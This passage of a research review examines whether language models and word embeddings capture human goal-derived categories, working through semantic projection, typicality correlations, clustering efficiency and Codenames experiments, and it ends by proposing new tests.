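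Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add that a similarity score isn't enough to determine what a network represents. The same internal activity might correlate with dogs, with a certain pattern of light, or with anything that looks like a dog in poor lighting. They recommend examining what the activity does when the network performs a particular task, and question whether it makes sense to say what a network represents without specifying a task.

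A cleaner test would train networks on recordings that nobody had selected or labeled, such as the output of weather instruments, and have each network predict different things. Language models are at the opposite extreme because they learn from people's descriptions of things and their uses.

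## 2022 to 2026: language models and human goal-based categories

Language models learn by predicting words in text, most of which people wrote while pursuing goals. Packing lists include both passports and toothbrushes, and advice about house fires may mention pets and documents in the same sentence. A model could learn these groupings without ever travelling or owning a house.

So a model might be able to produce a goal-based category when asked, without the category affecting what it does the rest of the time. Nearly all the evidence so far is about what models produce when asked or what researchers can find inside them.

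### Size and danger in word vectors

Some of this work uses word embeddings, which are simpler than language models. An embedding gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, based on which words tend to appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the distance between two vectors measures how alike the words are overall. But people compare things in particular respects. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, give the example of dolphins and alligators, which are similar in size but not in how dangerous they are.

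Their method, semantic projection, compares things in one respect by placing them on a scale between two opposite words. Subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" gives a scale of size. The method places an animal on this scale by multiplying the animal's vector and the scale's vector number by number, adding the products, and dividing by the length of the scale's vector.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with "small" at (1, 1) and "large" at (5, 4). The size scale is then (4, 3), and its length is √(16 + 9) = 5. If "safe" is at (4, 1) and "dangerous" at (1, 5), the danger scale is (−3, 4), which also has length 5.

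| Animal | Vector | Size | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | (4, 3) | 5 | 0 |
| Alligator | (1, 7) | 5 | 5 |
| Mouse | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0 |

The dolphin matches the alligator in size and the mouse in danger, although the vectors stay the same. The ideal rule of Voorspoels and colleagues uses the same calculation, but they fitted the direction to people's ratings, whereas here it comes from two words.

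Grand and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals and size, with 25 people rating each. The correlation between the projections and the ratings had a median of .47 and ranged from −.15, for cities and cost, to .94, for first names and gender. The median fell to .06 when they used only one end of the scale, such as the words for "large", instead of both.

Danger matters only to someone who can get hurt, so simple word statistics can evidently preserve some of what people care about. The poor result for cities shows that they don't preserve all of it. Because a researcher chooses the scale, the method shows that the statistics contain the information but not that anything in the program uses it.

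### Category members and typical members

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, made the largest of these comparisons between models and human categories. They combined three classic studies, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, into a set of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They examined the vectors for these items in more than 40 models, but couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because outsiders can't see their vectors.

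The paper tested category membership by using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort each model's vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' best layers scored about .55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached .60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Choosing the best layer somewhat inflates the scores. The paper gives an average of about .45 for the input layer, but most of the individual scores in its appendix are below .2, so it's unclear how well that layer does.

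To test typicality, they measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for the category's name. If a model represents typicality as people do, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The table gives some of the correlations with human ratings, computed from the input layer's vectors.

| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, a simple word embedding | .44 | .35 | .44 |
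| BERT-large | .38 | .28 | .25 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | .12 | .16 | .16 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | .04 | .11 | .08 |

Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss most of their internal structure. But closeness between two vectors may be a poor measure of what a large model has learned about a concept such as "robin".

 

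Results differ when researchers ask a model directly. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, report that Heyman and Heyman found in 2024 that ChatGPT's typicality ratings were comparable to people's, with figures of .60 to .64. If these are correlations with average human ratings, ChatGPT matched the average almost as closely as one person would (about .71). Earlier models did worse. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, found only modest effects of typicality.

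Pedrotti and colleagues tested how well language models can list members of a category. They had 365 Italian speakers name kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and hammers, and gave several open models the same task. About 82% of the best model's answers appeared at least once in a large collection of Italian text. The others were often variations on a real phrase. For instance, the model went from "candelabrum with 5 arms" to one with 13. Barsalou suggested that people who lack a ready-made list generate candidates and then test each one, and these models seem to have done more generating than testing.

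None of these results provides much evidence about goal-based categories. The categories that Shani and colleagues name, including birds, fruit, furniture and clothing, are all common taxonomic ones.

### Why goal-based groups look inefficient

Shani and colleagues also compared how efficiently models and people group things. Good groups should be few, so that they are cheap to describe, but their members should also be close together. The score adds up the two costs, and lower is better:

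L = bits + spread

The spread is the average squared distance between an item and the center of its group. For N items in groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on,

bits = log₂N − (n₁ × log₂n₁ + n₂ × log₂n₂ + …) / N

For example, suppose a model places a dog, a rat, a photograph album and a phone book at 0, 1, 6 and 7 on a line.

| Grouping | Bits | Spread | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and rat; album and phone book | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
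| Dog and album; rat and phone book | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| All four together | 0 | 9.25 | 9.25 |
| Each by itself | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The second row divides the four things as someone in a burning house might, into those to save and those to leave. By this measure, that division is worse than having no groups at all. Any category that cuts across clusters will score badly, however useful it is.

The models' groups had lower scores than the human categories for every number of groups that Shani and colleagues tried. The researchers took this as evidence that models favor compression, while people keep detail that helps them think flexibly. But k-means is designed to minimize the spread within groups, and the human categories were apparently scored using distances taken from the models. The human categories were therefore likely to score higher, whatever people use them for.

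### Judging by size or by kind

In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested flexibility more directly by changing the question. They used 46 round objects, 25 of them artifacts and 21 fruits or vegetables. A question might be whether an orange is more like a tennis ball or a watermelon. The tennis ball is the better answer when comparing by size, and the watermelon when comparing by kind.

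They asked three open models such questions, sometimes specifying size or kind and sometimes just asking which object was more similar. They used the answers to make a map of the objects for each model, and compared it with maps based on people's judgments.

| Correlation with people's maps | Gemma 2, 27B | Gemma 2, 9B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No respect specified, compared with people judging kind | .72 | .71 | .79 |
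| No respect specified, compared with people judging size | .50 | .55 | .57 |
| Asked about kind, compared with people judging kind | .82 | .76 | .79 |
| Asked about size, compared with people judging size | .63 | .54 | .34 |

Unless told otherwise, the models grouped things mainly by kind. People may well do the same, but the study had no human group that was not told how to compare things. Asking about size made the models' answers more accurate but did not reliably make their maps more like people's, and Qwen's map matched people's less closely than it did with no instruction. The researchers also tried to change the models' judgments by altering their internal activity, but this worked less well than asking.

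Another way to change the context is to give a model a role. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, showed two models 28,250 pictures and counted how often their descriptions included the basic-level name, such as "airplane". The models used it in 60% and 52% of their descriptions. When they had to answer as experts on whatever was in the picture, the rates fell to 54% and 49%. Human experts also use more specific names, but the models' rates may have fallen because they had to announce their expertise first, which left less room for the description within the limit of 30 tokens (words or parts of words). A description without the basic-level name also doesn't necessarily contain a more specific one.

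### Making up categories in Codenames

Playing the board game Codenames is closer to forming ad hoc categories. The board has 25 words, and one player gives a one-word clue meant to lead a teammate to several of their team's words and no others. In *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames*, Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen (2025) had language models play both roles against a simple program that uncovered one of its own words each turn.

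In one condition, all the words from a category such as fish or furniture belonged to the same team, so the category's name made a good clue. In another, the words from each category were split between the teams and the other cards. The clue "fish" would also match the opponent's words, so the model had to find a link between words from different categories.

| Games won | Categories kept together | Categories split up |
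|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 28.6% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 | 100% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 100% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 100% | 0% |

The contrast is striking, but each condition had only ten boards, and the study had no human players for comparison. People would probably find the split boards much harder too. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their low scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

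*Do You Get the Hint?* (2025) compares people with seven language models on the board game Concept, in which one player picks clues from a fixed set and another guesses the idea behind them. People succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the models did clearly worse.

Finding a link between words is only part of what people do with a goal-derived category. A clue such as "beyond" can connect "afterworld" with "existentialism", but neither word serves a goal, and no ideal makes one a better example than the other.

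### Repeating the 1985 study on a model

A limited search found no study that tests current language models on goal-derived categories the way Barsalou tested people in 1985. Such a study would be cheap to run. A model would rate how typical each item is of a category such as "things to take from one's home during a fire". It would separately rate how similar the items are to each other, how close each is to the ideal, and how often people encounter each as a member of the category. Partial correlations would show which of these three ratings predicts the typicality ratings.

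If ideals predicted the model's ratings and similarity to the other members hardly did, as Barsalou found with people, text alone would be enough to learn how people grade such categories. If similarity were the better predictor, the model's ratings would follow the pattern for common categories such as birds or furniture. Researchers would need some new categories, because the model's training text may include studies of the old ones. They could also run the analysis on the model's internal vectors, perhaps using semantic projection to measure closeness to the ideal.

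### When nobody asks for the category

Even if a model's ratings matched people's perfectly, this would not show whether the categories organize the model's own behavior. A model that ranks photograph albums above wardrobes as things to save from a fire may only be reproducing people's choices.

Training with rewards could also lead a model to form such groups. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) describes training a model on a simplified version of Codenames, in which a clue has to connect several of the team's words. A model trained this way learns from how well its groups work in the game, as well as from imitating how people group words. The game still relies on human associations because the words and their meanings come from people.

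A cleaner test could build on Chin-Parker and Birdwhistell's work, in which they gave people circuit boards. Researchers could give two copies of one model the same unfamiliar objects and train each copy to use them for a different task, without mentioning categories. They could then check which objects each copy treats as alike, for instance by teaching it a new fact about one object and seeing which others it applies the fact to. No human text would describe these objects, so if the copies grouped them differently, the difference would have to come from the tasks.
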